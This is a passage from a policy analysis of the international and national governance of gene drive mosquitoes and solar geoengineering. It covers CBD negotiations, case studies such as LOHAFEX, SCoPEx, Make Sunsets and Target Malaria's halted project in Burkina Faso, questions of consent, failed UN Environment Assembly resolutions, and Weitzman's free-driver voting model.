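| Subject | What delegates had agreed | What remained in brackets |
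|---|---|---|
| Action plan for training and technology | That it should support national priorities without duplicating other plans | Whether to adopt it or only take note of it; whether to call it voluntary |
| Precaution | Nothing in the main decision | Whether to "remind" or "urge" governments, and whether to add "science-based" |
| Horizon scanning | Nothing | Whether to recognise its importance |
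| New expert group | Nothing | Whether to create one or declare it unnecessary "at the present time" |
| Review of the CBD's work since 2010 | A report in time for COP19 | What the scientific body should do with the report |

Delegates had agreed to note the benefits of synthetic biology, with the caveat that the listed examples were illustrations that the expert group had not assessed. But they had not agreed to note the lack of a clear method for identifying new developments and assessing their effects on biodiversity. They accepted precaution as a guiding principle for people who use the training plan, but a paragraph applying it to governments' own decisions on research and release stayed in brackets, meaning it was not agreed. The main paragraphs do not mention gene drives by name. The proposed expert group would have dealt with artificial intelligence, uses in conservation or methods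 of assessment. Gene drives against invasive species could have been covered as a use in conservation.

Both camps wanted training, but for different purposes. In its *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research asked governments to strengthen, adopt and prioritize the plan so that countries could explore what the technology offers. In *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026), Third World Network wanted the plan to focus on assessment and regulation, including liability for damage. A course that teaches regulators to model how a drive spreads would serve both purposes. The main conflict was over horizon scanning and precaution, as Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* also reports.

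Governments reached agreement at Yerevan in October, and the Convention on Biological Diversity announced decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of living modified organisms (LMOs). Because the COP works by consensus, at least one government must have given way on each disputed point, but the announcement does not identify which. It is also not yet clear which of the bracketed options governments kept. The subject attracted little attention. Carbon Brief, for example, did not give it a separate heading in its long account of the key outcomes.

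The decision on synthetic biology is soft law whatever its final wording. The 2018 conditions also remain unless the parties expressly withdrew them, and the undisputed opening line of the August draft recalled decision 14/19.

### Is the CBD losing its hold on biotechnology?

Some legal scholars see these decisions as part of a longer decline, which they call de-legalization. They compare rules by how strongly each binds states, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to anyone other than the states. Between 2000 and 2010 the CBD's members concluded three binding protocols, all concerning biotechnology in some way, and they have concluded none since. The scholars find that newer decisions are less binding and less precise, and that the bodies meant to follow them up are weaker.

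Their examples include horizon scanning, voluntary risk guidance and the sharing of profits from digital genetic data. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 created binding duties for physical samples, such as a plant that a drug company wants to study. After companies began to work from published gene sequences instead, the COP set up a fund in 2024, but it only invited governments to encourage companies to pay into it, and the suggested rates were only indicative. Carbon Brief reports that the fund was nearly empty two years later, which supports the scholars' concern about voluntary wording.

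They attribute the change mainly to shifting alliances. In the 1990s, many developing countries wanted strict rules on organisms that foreign companies would sell them. As biotechnology industries have spread, fewer governments see themselves only as importers who need protection.

For gene drives, the thesis is only partly right. Governments have not repealed any binding rule, and the liability supplement took effect as recently as 2018. The 2018 conditions were never binding. The new risk guidance is more precise than anything governments had before, so the rules have become stronger on one of the three scales. But the making of new law has stalled, which is a serious problem because existing law deals so poorly with organisms that cross borders by themselves. A new protocol could fix that, unlike more voluntary guidance.

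Gene drive researchers would answer that most countries lack trained people rather than new law. A health ministry considering a release needs people who can read a population model, inspect an insectary and monitor mosquitoes for years afterwards. A binding duty to assess risk achieves little if nobody in the country can do the assessment. Organisms, places and purposes also differ so much that a single global rule could be too strict for a drive confined to one island and too lax for one that could cross a continent.

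This is a good argument about national regulation. The researchers have an interest in rules that keep release possible, just as Third World Network campaigns for stricter ones, but the shortage of regulators is real and both groups say so. Even if better training showed B exactly what A's mosquitoes would do, however, B would still have no right to refuse them.

### Health, pest and weapons bodies

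The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most detailed advice on testing modified mosquitoes, published in 2014 and revised in 2021 to cover gene drives more fully. The guidance recommends moving from the laboratory to small confined trials, then to larger releases, and finally to long-term monitoring, with a decision at each stage on whether to continue. Before recommending a new type of mosquito control, the WHO normally wants at least two good trials showing that it reduces disease, not just insect numbers. Many health ministries and donors follow these recommendations, so a refusal could leave a project without money.

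The WHO does not license gene drive releases. Its binding International Health Regulations require governments to report events that may become international health emergencies and to control disease-carrying insects around ports and airports. A gene drive that reduced malaria would be unlikely to count as such an emergency, even if it spread into a country that had not agreed to it. The United States, where some of the research takes place, left the organisation in January 2026.

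Two other bodies set standards for pests and animal diseases. The International Plant Protection Convention has a standard for judging whether an LMO could be a plant pest, which would be relevant to a gene drive in a fruit fly. The World Organisation for Animal Health covers animal diseases and the safety of trade in animals. Neither body's standards help much with malaria mosquitoes, which do not eat crops and mainly threaten people.

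Their standards carry weight because of trade law. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government's import restrictions against pests are presumed to comply if they follow these standards, and otherwise the government generally needs a scientific risk assessment. The rules limit how a country can keep an insect out but don't restrain the country that released it. They can also clash with the Cartagena Protocol. In 2006 a WTO panel heard a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about European delays in approving modified crops. The EU wanted the panel to take the Protocol into account, but the panel saw no obligation to do so because some WTO members, including all three complainants, had not joined it.

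The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 would apply if somebody built a gene drive to destroy an enemy's crops or make its mosquitoes more dangerous. Its members may not develop or keep biological agents that have no peaceful justification. The test is purpose, as it is in the ban on hostile environmental modification, so the convention allows a public health project even if its mosquitoes enter another country without that country's consent. It also allows military research on defences against gene drives. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

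| Body | Does it cover gene drives? | Members | Can it bind states on this? | How are decisions taken? | Can it assess and enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | Yes | 196 parties, without the United States | General duties only; decision 14/19 is soft law | Consensus | Expert groups; no enforcement |
| Cartagena Protocol | Yes, most strongly for shipments | 173 parties, without the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia or Russia | Yes | Importing country on shipments; consensus on common rules | National assessments; a compliance committee that mainly helps |
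| Liability supplement | Yes, after damage from an LMO that crossed a border | A little over 50 parties | Yes | National authorities | National authorities and courts |
| WHO | Yes, as tools against disease | Most states; the United States has left | Not on releases | Usually consensus; voting possible | Reviews trials; cannot stop a release |
| Plant and animal health bodies | Only for plant pests and animal health | More than 180 members each, with the United States | Indirectly, through trade law | Usually consensus | Standards; WTO panels can judge import restrictions |
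| Biological Weapons Convention | Only for hostile purposes | Nearly 190 parties, with the United States | Yes | Consensus | No inspectors; complaints go to the Security Council |

Governments know that these mandates overlap and leave gaps. In one of the few unbracketed parts of the August draft, they asked the CBD's secretariat to map other organisations' work on synthetic biology, and a footnote lists the WHO and the biological weapons secretariat among those organisations. The report is due before COP19, which would meet in 2030 on the usual two-year cycle. The first gene drive mosquitoes would be released in 2029, according to a newspaper headline in East Africa.

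## Who has decided when experiments were proposed?

No international body has yet licensed or stopped a geoengineering experiment or a release of modified mosquitoes. National ministries have made most decisions, and a city council, a state-owned launch company and several private funders have made others. International texts have mattered mainly when someone inside a country used them in an argument.

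### Iron in the Southern Ocean and off Canada

In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town carrying 20 tonnes of iron sulfate for LOHAFEX, a joint experiment by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography. The scientists planned to spread it over 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean, at about 0.07 grams per square metre, and follow the resulting algal bloom for several weeks.

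ETC Group and other campaigners objected that the LOHAFEX experiment would go against a CBD decision of May 2008, which asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place before there was an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. The only exception was for small studies "within coastal waters", and LOHAFEX was heading for the open ocean. Germany had hosted the meeting that adopted the decision, and its environment ministry wanted the experiment stopped. The research ministry, which was responsible for the cruise, suspended the experiment while the ship was at sea, ordered outside scientific and legal reviews, and let it go ahead about two weeks later. Supporters could point to the London parties' resolution of October 2008, which allows legitimate research in any waters.

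Each side therefore had a non-binding international text in its favour, and the ministry in charge of the research made the decision. In the experiment, small crustaceans ate much of the bloom and little carbon sank, which was a bad result for the companies that hoped to sell carbon credits.

The release off Canada in July 2012 was five times as large, and no authority had approved it. The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company set up by the village of Old Massett, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulfate in the Pacific, some 370 kilometres west of the Haida Gwaii islands. The American businessman Russ George had promoted the project, and the village put about 2.5 million Canadian dollars into it. The village hoped to feed young salmon with the resulting plankton and to sell carbon credits.

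Most outsiders learned of the release in October, when ETC Group alerted the press. Canada's environment ministry said it had warned the organisers beforehand, and it investigated them under a national law that requires a permit for disposal at sea. Officers searched the company's offices in March 2013, but no prosecution is publicly known. The president of the Haida Nation said that villagers had voted for a salmon project and that nobody had told them it might breach an international agreement. The London parties expressed "grave concern", and the case added to the pressure for their 2013 amendment. Supporters credited the iron with large salmon runs the following year, but the project had no untreated area for comparison, so nobody could establish whether the iron had caused them.

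### Harvard's balloon and a ship in California

Researchers at Harvard University designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study how particles behave in the stratosphere. Roughly 20 kilometres up, a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, in a plume about a kilometre long. It would then fly back through the plume to measure it. The team planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything.

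In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in four countries, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop anywhere. Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had held a public discussion in Sweden. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company due to launch the balloon, withdrew. The team never flew it elsewhere, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project was over.

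No regulator had refused permission for the flight, and the objectors had no legal veto. They did not need one, because the launch company did not want to be involved in a dispute.

A city council stopped the next well-known American test. In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study the particles that might brighten clouds. The city ordered a halt after the press reported on the work. Its consultants found no significant risk to health or wildlife, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the spraying resume. Officials and residents resented how little they had heard about it in advance.

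### Two companies

Make Sunsets, the American start-up behind the sulfur balloons, began without asking anyone's permission. In 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman launched two balloons in Baja California, each with a few grams of sulfur dioxide. The balloons carried no instruments to show whether they reached the stratosphere. The company offered "cooling credits" at $10 per gram and claimed that each gram would offset the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

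In January 2023, a few weeks after the press reported the launches, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It complained that nobody had notified the government or local communities, and it cited the CBD's decision X/33 as a moratorium. This is the clearest known case of a government acting on that decision. The decision is not binding, but it gave the ministry an accepted reason to step in quickly.

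In the United States, where Make Sunsets continued operating, anyone who modifies the weather must report it to the government at least ten days ahead but does not need a permit. In April 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency used its authority over air pollution to demand information from the company.

Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, has much more money and has been more cautious. It is developing its own reflective particle and the equipment to disperse and monitor it. In October 2025 it announced a $60 million investment round, bringing its total funding to about $75 million. Its leaders have said they would deploy the system only for governments and would keep the particles inside the aircraft during early high-altitude tests.

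Critics object mainly to secrecy and the profit motive. Outside scientists could not test Stardust's particle because the company kept the composition confidential, and investors will normally expect a return that only deployment could bring. Stardust's promise to wait for a government contract is voluntary and leaves open which government would be enough. The company could keep that promise by working for one country even if every neighbouring country objected.

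### Bans by US states

Several US states have passed outright bans. Tennessee passed the first in 2024, prohibiting the release of substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Legislators introduced similar bills in more than two dozen other states that year.

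Many supporters of these laws believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the white trails behind aircraft come from a secret spraying programme. Others are concerned about consent and safety. The laws are broad enough to cover small experiments as well as cloud seeding, which farmers and water agencies use to increase rain or snow.

These state bans are among the few rules that make solar geoengineering a punishable offence, which the CBD's members have never attempted. But they apply only to releases within the state, so Florida could not prosecute a programme based in Nevada, even though its particles would reach Florida within weeks. The bans would be more effective against university scientists, who usually need a local site and a permit, than against a national government with its own aircraft.

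### The British agency's own conditions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund risky research, runs the largest public programme known to include outdoor tests. The programme, Exploring Climate Cooling, has a budget of £56.8 million, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). That is about as much as Stardust has raised, at recent exchange rates.

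In May 2025 ARIA announced 21 projects, five of which included possible outdoor experiments. In one of them, a balloon would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring the dust back without releasing it. Other teams planned to pump seawater onto Arctic sea ice to thicken it or to spray seawater to brighten clouds.

ARIA set its own conditions for this work. Outdoor tests must be small and short, have reversible effects, and release nothing toxic. Before they start, researchers must publish an assessment of the environmental effects and consult local people. A committee of outside experts, chaired by the climate scientist Piers Forster, advises on the programme. ARIA does not fund deployment, and the British government has said it has no plans to deploy.

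ARIA's conditions are stricter than any that apply to Make Sunsets, and they address the complaints about consultation that ended the tests in Sweden and Alameda. But ARIA both pays for the research and decides whether it meets the rules. Ministers have little say over which projects it chooses, and Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. ARIA could also change its conditions without asking another country. That hardly matters for a few milligrams of dust, because no other country would notice the physical effects, but it would matter if other funders treated ARIA's rules as sufficient for much larger tests.

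### Mosquitoes without a drive

All field releases in preparation for gene drives have so far used modified mosquitoes without a drive. Without a drive, a modification normally fades if it harms its carriers, so a team can practise breeding, releasing and tracking the insects without risking an irreversible spread. Regulators and villagers also get some experience of the process.

Target Malaria made the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa on 1 July 2019 in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* reports that the team obtained national authorisation and the village's agreement before releasing about 6,400 males. The males were sterile, so the modification disappeared when they died.

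The second stage used fertile males that father almost only sons. An enzyme damages the X chromosome in their sperm, and since daughters need an X from their father, few are born. The sons inherit the modification at the ordinary rate, so it should become rarer over several generations.

Target Malaria had three official approvals for this stage, as well as the villages' agreement. The National Biosafety Agency authorised the release on 11 July 2025, the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later, and the national ethics committee for health research approved it. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan, according to Kupferschmidt (2025), *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*.

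One week later the government stopped the project. According to an opinion article in The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, judicial police sealed the offices and laboratories of the state research institute that ran it and searched the scientists' vehicles for mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that the ministry also ordered the destruction of the remaining samples. Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, adds that the authorities used insecticide against the males already released in the village.

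The research ministry also supervises the biosafety agency that had approved the release six weeks earlier. The conditions in CBD decision 14/19 did not apply because the insects had no gene drive. No foreign government or treaty body took part in the approval or the reversal.

### Why did Burkina Faso change its mind?

Local campaigners had opposed the project for years. Adegoke (2025) reports in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* that anti-Western activists called the project a danger to the country's "health sovereignty" and welcomed its closure. A coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the August release. The country's military rulers were also pressuring other foreign-backed organisations, according to a report by the news agency AFP, carried by EWN as *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025).

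False claims also played a part. WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report* (2024) records that influencers in Burkina Faso blamed Target Malaria for a rise in dengue fever. The project worked on a different kind of mosquito from the one that transmits dengue, and it had released no modified insects since 2019. T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) alleges that a disinformation campaign coordinated from Russia helped cause the closure.

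Russia has close ties with the military government and may well have strengthened the opposition, but the decision can be explained without Russian influence. Campaigners were already disputing the project in 2018, when the planned release in Burkina Faso prompted calls for a worldwide moratorium at the CBD. The government had its own political reasons to act against a programme backed by American funders and a British university. There was also a reasonable question, separate from any disinformation, about who had agreed to the long-term plan, because villagers who accept the release of a few thousand short-lived male mosquitoes have not thereby accepted a gene drive.

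Nakkazi reports that the closure also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes. By August 2026, according to Think Global Health, the Ugandan team was still working with regulators and communities, and with mosquito strains that carry no gene drive, but it had no releases planned.

### Djibouti and Tanzania

Djibouti's government sought out modified mosquitoes after its presidential health adviser heard in 2019 about insects that the British company Oxitec was using in Brazil, according to *Djibouti experiments with GM mosquito against malaria*. The country had nearly eliminated malaria before an invasive Asian species, *Anopheles stephensi*, began spreading it in cities. Oxitec's males carry a gene that kills their female offspring, so the wild population should shrink while releases continue and recover after they stop.

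Genetically engineered mosquitoes arrived in Djibouti in December 2023, and national regulators approved a first trial in Ambouli, a district of the capital, according to allAfrica's *Djibouti is feeling a new buzz*. The programme released 40,000 mosquitoes in May 2024. Oxitec (2024) called this the first release of a genetically engineered mosquito in East Africa and the second on the continent. Weekly releases began that October and were to last six months. Oxitec (2025) then announced a local production unit and wider releases in and around Djibouti City.

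Nobody has yet shown that the programme reduces malaria in Djibouti. In July 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1,868,603 to a 36-month evaluation of mosquitoes and disease (*London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine*, 2026). LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes the evaluation's results as preparation for larger studies. The evaluation should be more convincing than a company's own figures, although it starts two years after the first release.

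Three differences may explain why Djibouti continued when Burkina Faso stopped. The two governments had different relations with the West, Djibouti's ministries were partners in the programme from the beginning, and Oxitec's insects have no connection to a planned gene drive. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

Tanzania is closer to a working gene drive but has not released anything. Scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute, working with Imperial College London, engineered mosquitoes to carry genes for two protective molecules, one found in frogs and the other in honeybees. Duncan reports that these molecules prevented the main malaria parasite from developing in the insects. The team used parasites circulating locally, whereas earlier laboratory work had used old strains. It did all the work in a purpose-built secure laboratory, and the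 Gates Foundation supported the programme.

At a scientific conference in Arusha in June 2026, Tanzanian researchers and health experts called gene drive mosquitoes promising, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). But Tanzania's regulators still have to decide on any release. Equatorial Guinea may face its own decision, since the University of California Malaria Initiative has joined the country's plan to eliminate malaria, according to UC Davis' *UC Malaria Initiative Expands Acivities to Equatorial Guinea*.

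### Towards joint decisions in Africa

African institutions have been preparing for a gene drive that crosses borders. The African Union set up a panel on emerging technologies in 2017, according to *AUDA-NEPAD launches the 2nd edition APET report on gene drives*, by Mugoya, who manages regulatory affairs for Target Malaria. The panel's 2018 report called gene drive mosquitoes a promising option for controlling malaria alongside other methods. Ministers and the Union's Executive Council later endorsed that recommendation, according to *Africa leads the way on genetically modified mosquitoes*, by Grey-Johnson, a director at the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD.

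AUDA-NEPAD works with the West African Health Organization on a regional programme for mosquito control. The programme brings together health, biosafety and environment regulators, ethics committees and malaria specialists from several countries. They are developing common guidelines on biosafety, ethics and risk assessment, so a developer could eventually prepare one set of evidence for several governments. Regulators in neighbouring countries would also learn about a proposal long before released mosquitoes crossed the border.

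In May 2026 about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to work on a wider regional roadmap for governing genetic methods of controlling disease carriers. WHO Africa's *African countries chart path for safe use of emerging genetic technologies* names AUDA-NEPAD and the WHO as leaders of the work, with support from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity. Participants also tried out a toolkit for identifying risks and public concerns before a technology arrives.

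So far these arrangements only coordinate advice, and each government still makes its own decision. Ghana's regulator could read the same assessment as Côte d'Ivoire's and reject it, and the mosquitoes could still reach Ghana. The Cartagena Protocol allows binding regional agreements, but the common guidelines are not one. The West African Health Organization is also part of ECOWAS, the regional bloc that Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025. Any joint decision made through it would need another way to include these three large neighbouring countries, which have a heavy malaria burden.

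### Who can consent?

Field teams usually ask for two kinds of agreement. They ask individuals to consent to research on themselves, such as letting scientists collect mosquitoes that land on their skin. For a release of mosquitoes, they seek the community's acceptance through meetings and local representatives. They cannot ask for individual consent in the usual sense, because a release affects everyone nearby, including those who refuse.

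Moloo (2018) argued that consent from "only a handful of local residents" was not enough for experiments that would set a precedent worldwide. This objection is weak against the 2019 release of sterile males, which could hardly have affected anyone outside Bana. It is much stronger against a gene drive designed to spread across a region, because the people in the first village would be deciding for millions of others.

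National governments claim the right to decide for everyone in their territory, and Burkina Faso used that claim to override villages that had agreed. Campaigners there also spoke on behalf of the nation, although nobody had elected them. Grey-Johnson calls community engagement "nonnegotiable" and wants African ownership of the technology, but a continental agency cannot consent for a village or a state. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* suggests that the African public may have the final say. No country has yet arranged a vote or any other procedure that would let a whole region's public decide.

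A workable system would probably need agreement at several levels, with villages able to refuse to host a release and neighbouring governments able to refuse one likely to reach them. But each additional veto makes it easier for a small group to block something that could save many children. If 15 governments each had a veto and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, there would be about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that all of them would agree. Real governments influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why supporters of gene drives prefer coordination to a right of refusal.

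### Who was stopped and who was not

| Case | Amount | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | 20 tonnes of iron sulfate planned | German research ministry | Allowed after a suspension |
| Off western Canada, 2012 | About 100 tonnes of iron sulfate | The company itself | Release completed; investigation afterwards |
| SCoPEx test flight, 2021 | No particles | Swedish Space Corporation | Cancelled |
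| Make Sunsets in Mexico, 2022 | A few grams of sulfur dioxide | The company itself | Launches completed; ban announced afterwards |
| Alameda, 2024 | Sea-salt spray | City council | Stopped |
| Djibouti, since 2024 | 40,000 mosquitoes in the first release | National government | Expanded |
| Burkina Faso, 2025 | About 16,000 mosquitoes | National regulators, then the research ministry | Approved, then stopped |

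Physical risk explains very little about which experiments proceeded. The largest release of iron went ahead, while objectors stopped a balloon flight that would have released nothing. They worried mostly about where the research might lead, a concern that didn't depend on the size of the first test.

Openness explains more of the difference in outcomes. Harvard published its plans and appointed a committee to question them, which gave opponents time and a place to object. The organisers in Canada and Mexico kept quiet until they had finished. If responsible teams conclude that disclosure leads to cancellation, more of them may choose secrecy. But LOHAFEX and the Djibouti programme went ahead despite public attention. In both cases, a ministry wanted the work done and had the authority to defend it. The comparison is also incomplete because the table would not include any experiments that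 stayed secret.

National governments can reverse their decisions quickly, which has so far been a useful safeguard. Burkina Faso could stop its project a week after the release because the modification would have faded anyway. With an invasive gene drive, stopping then would probably have been too late, because the team had already released far more mosquitoes than the roughly seventy that started an invasion in simulations by Noble and colleagues. The national decision on such a drive would have to be right and politically secure before the first release.

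### De facto governance

Researchers and funders influence these technologies long before a government has to approve anything. In 2018 the political scientists Aarti Gupta and Ina Möller described this as de facto governance, in which people steer a field without formal authority. In de jure governance, by contrast, states govern through treaties, laws and official decisions.

Gupta and Möller studied expert assessments of geoengineering. In 2009, a review by Britain's Royal Society divided the subject into removing carbon dioxide and reflecting sunlight. Later reports and research programmes adopted this division, so it shaped which methods governments compared and which specialists they consulted. An assessment that calls for more research can also make that research seem a normal part of climate policy, even if it warns against deployment.

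Bruggink (2024), in *Emerging Anticipatory Governance of Solar Geoengineering*, applied the idea of de facto governance to three groups of experts. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement initiative wants to make the technology unacceptable. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a panel of former political leaders and other public figures, recommended a moratorium on deployment together with more research. Call for Balance was an open letter from scientists who support research. Bruggink argues that each group tries to make solar geoengineering more or less normal as a policy option. Campaigners for a ban are therefore part of de facto governance too. Gupta supervised this master's thesis and also helped start the non-use initiative.

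The concept is broad enough that almost any influential report could count as governance. A stricter test is whether the report, rule or committee changed what somebody did. ARIA's conditions meet this test because a team that rejects them does not get the money. Harvard's advisory committee also met it, since it helped stop a balloon flight despite having no legal power. The evidence that open letters meet it is weaker, and Bruggink writes mostly about their potential effects.

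Funding is probably the strongest influence. The Gates Foundation has supported Target Malaria, the Tanzanian laboratory work and the evaluation in Djibouti, so one private foundation has done much to determine which mosquitoes African regulators will review. Open Philanthropy, another American funder, gave Target Malaria a grant that covered outreach and regulatory support as well as science. These grants can help poor countries examine a technology properly, but they also mean that much of the expertise available to a regulator comes from people with the same funder as the applicant.

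In solar geoengineering, philanthropists also organise the discussion. Heatmap reports that a climate emergencies initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy, a two-year-old nonprofit, organised the three-day summit in Reykjavik in October 2026. The summit was closed to the public, and its participants had no power to approve an experiment. But researchers who met funders there could find partners and make plans that governments would hear about later.

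Two staff members of DSG, which followed the CBD talks, attended the summit and published their impressions in *Big ambitions, bigger questions*. They found that people from the Global South and from communities most exposed to climate change made up a small share of participants, partly because Reykjavik is expensive and hard to reach. They also noticed some participants pushing for faster research with fewer constraints. A few days earlier, at a larger public assembly on the Arctic in the same city, people had asked how local communities could influence research plans before work began, a question that received less attention at the summit.

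In private meetings, scientists can admit doubts more freely and opponents can talk without performing for an audience, but nobody outside the room can check which objections the organisers heard and set aside. British voters can at least press Parliament to change ARIA's budget or rules. People in the Sahel whose rainfall might change have no such influence over ARIA, and neither group has any over a private foundation.

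## Why have states not agreed on who decides?

People in the Sahel could in principle have a say through their governments' seats in the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA). In 2019 and 2024, governments at UNEA discussed draft resolutions on solar geoengineering but could not agree on either. Both drafts mainly asked for information, so neither would have restricted anyone.

### Two failures in Nairobi

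Switzerland led both attempts. In March 2019, with about ten co-sponsors, it proposed that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assess geoengineering methods and the options for governing them. The United States and Saudi Arabia resisted a broad review, and the United States argued that any assessment belonged with the IPCC, which has a narrower scientific remit. The European Union wanted the text to stress precaution, and Bolivia went further. McLaren and Corry report in *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* that supporters of an assessment blamed the proposal's collapse on the EU's demands and on the attempt to cover carbon removal and solar geoengineering in one text.

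In August 2023, Africa's environment ministers met in Addis Ababa and called for a global governance mechanism for the non-use of solar geoengineering. The call is not binding, but it gave African negotiators a common position to defend at the next UNEA session.

Switzerland returned in February 2024 with a draft that covered only solar geoengineering and would have set up an expert group. Negotiators reduced it to exploring options for a "repository" where governments could voluntarily collect existing scientific information. They could not agree on that either, and Switzerland withdrew the draft.

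The United States wanted the repository to hold only scientific material and called anything else "premature". It preferred to leave the work to the World Climate Research Programme, where two modellers chair the new activity on climate intervention. Many developing countries wanted the repository to cover law, ethics, human rights and security as well. They had a practical reason as well as a principled one, because climate models leave out most of what could go wrong politically. *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order* (McLaren and Corry, 2021) points out that technical assessments often assume a single planner for the whole world.

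African countries led the opposition to the American position. They wanted better access to information about the risks, but not a UN text that might make new research and experiments look legitimate. Every negotiated draft mentioned the African call for non-use. Pakistan and Fiji, both highly exposed to climate change, opposed solar geoengineering altogether. One proposal would have changed "potential risks" to "unacceptable risks" throughout the text.

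The EU tried to broker a compromise. India was more sympathetic than the United States to the original Swiss plan. China and Russia said little, though Russia helped the United States remove wording that might have implied open access to security assessments. India, China and Russia did not actively support a reference to non-use. Brazil asked for money to build research capacity in developing countries, and the United States and the African group eventually opposed it, for different reasons.

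The failure is odd because almost every government involved seemed to regard deployment as illegitimate. They disagreed about what a repository would lead to. The United States did not want regulation yet, and a repository that included law and politics could become a first step towards it. But limiting the repository to science could make it a first step towards use, which the African group did not want at all. Wording that reassured one side alarmed the other, and either could block the text because adopting it required consensus.

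One delegate suggested to McLaren and Corry that the United States believes it has a technological lead and might keep it by limiting what governments share. This was a guess about another government's motives, and the stated American reason, that governments should hear the science before taking positions, may have been sincere. McLaren and Corry think a deal might have been possible if the text had acknowledged the African call and allowed for more kinds of knowledge. They may be right, but the United States had also resisted a broader range of knowledge in 2019, so it is unclear why it would have given way.

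No government proposed a resolution on solar radiation modification at the next session of the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA-7), in December 2025. DSG's *Solar Radiation Modification Governance Brief for UNEA-7* cited political constraints and governments' uneven preparedness, and recommended expert dialogues and training instead of negotiations. After two failed drafts, a third would also have risked showing that governments had moved further apart.

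The near-agreement against deployment may not last. *Solar Radiation Management* (2026), a memo from the French foreign policy institute Ifri, cites a UNEP forecast that warming could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. At those temperatures some governments may want to use aerosols, and they will probably want different amounts.

### Free riders and free drivers

Cutting emissions is expensive for the country that does it, but everyone benefits. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding, and emissions are not cut enough. Solar geoengineering creates the opposite problem, because if it is cheap enough, the country that wants the most cooling can provide it alone, and the world ends up with too much cooling.

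In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) assumed that each state has a preferred level of cooling, that any state can add cooling at no cost, and that no state can remove it. Under these assumptions, a state that wants 0.5°C of cooling will do nothing once another state has supplied 1°C. The state that wants the most cooling keeps adding it until it reaches its preferred level, so every other state gets more than it wants.

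Weitzman's remedy is a vote, with a threshold that depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose each degree of excess cooling costs a state *a*, and each degree of shortfall costs it *b*. Let F be the share of states, weighted by population if desired, that already have as much cooling as they want. A small increase costs those states *a* per degree and saves the remaining share, 1 − F, *b* per degree. The increase is worth making as long as

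b(1 − F) > aF.

The two sides balance when F = b/(a+b). Total loss is therefore lowest at the level of cooling where a share b/(a+b) of states want no more cooling, which is the b/(a+b) quantile of their preferred levels. The remaining share, a/(a+b), want more. If an increase needs the support of a share a/(a+b), the voting stops at this level.

If too much and too little geoengineering are equally bad, the voting rule is an ordinary majority vote and the middle preference wins. Weitzman thought too much was the more dangerous error and weighted it three times as heavily, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. With that weighting, an increase would need 75% of the votes, while 25% would be enough to force a reduction.

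### Ten states and one thermostat

In an example with ten equal states, the preferred levels of cooling are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5°C. Without any rule, the state that prefers 1.5°C imposes it on the other nine. Under the 75% rule, an increase needs eight votes. Eight states vote to go from no cooling to 0.1°C, but only seven would vote to go on to 0.2°C, so the cooling stops at 0.1°C. Two states would like to go back to zero, but a reduction needs three votes.

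The table adds up the losses of all ten states, counting each degree of shortfall as 1 and each degree of excess as 3.

| Cooling (°C) | States wanting at least this much | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 31.8 |

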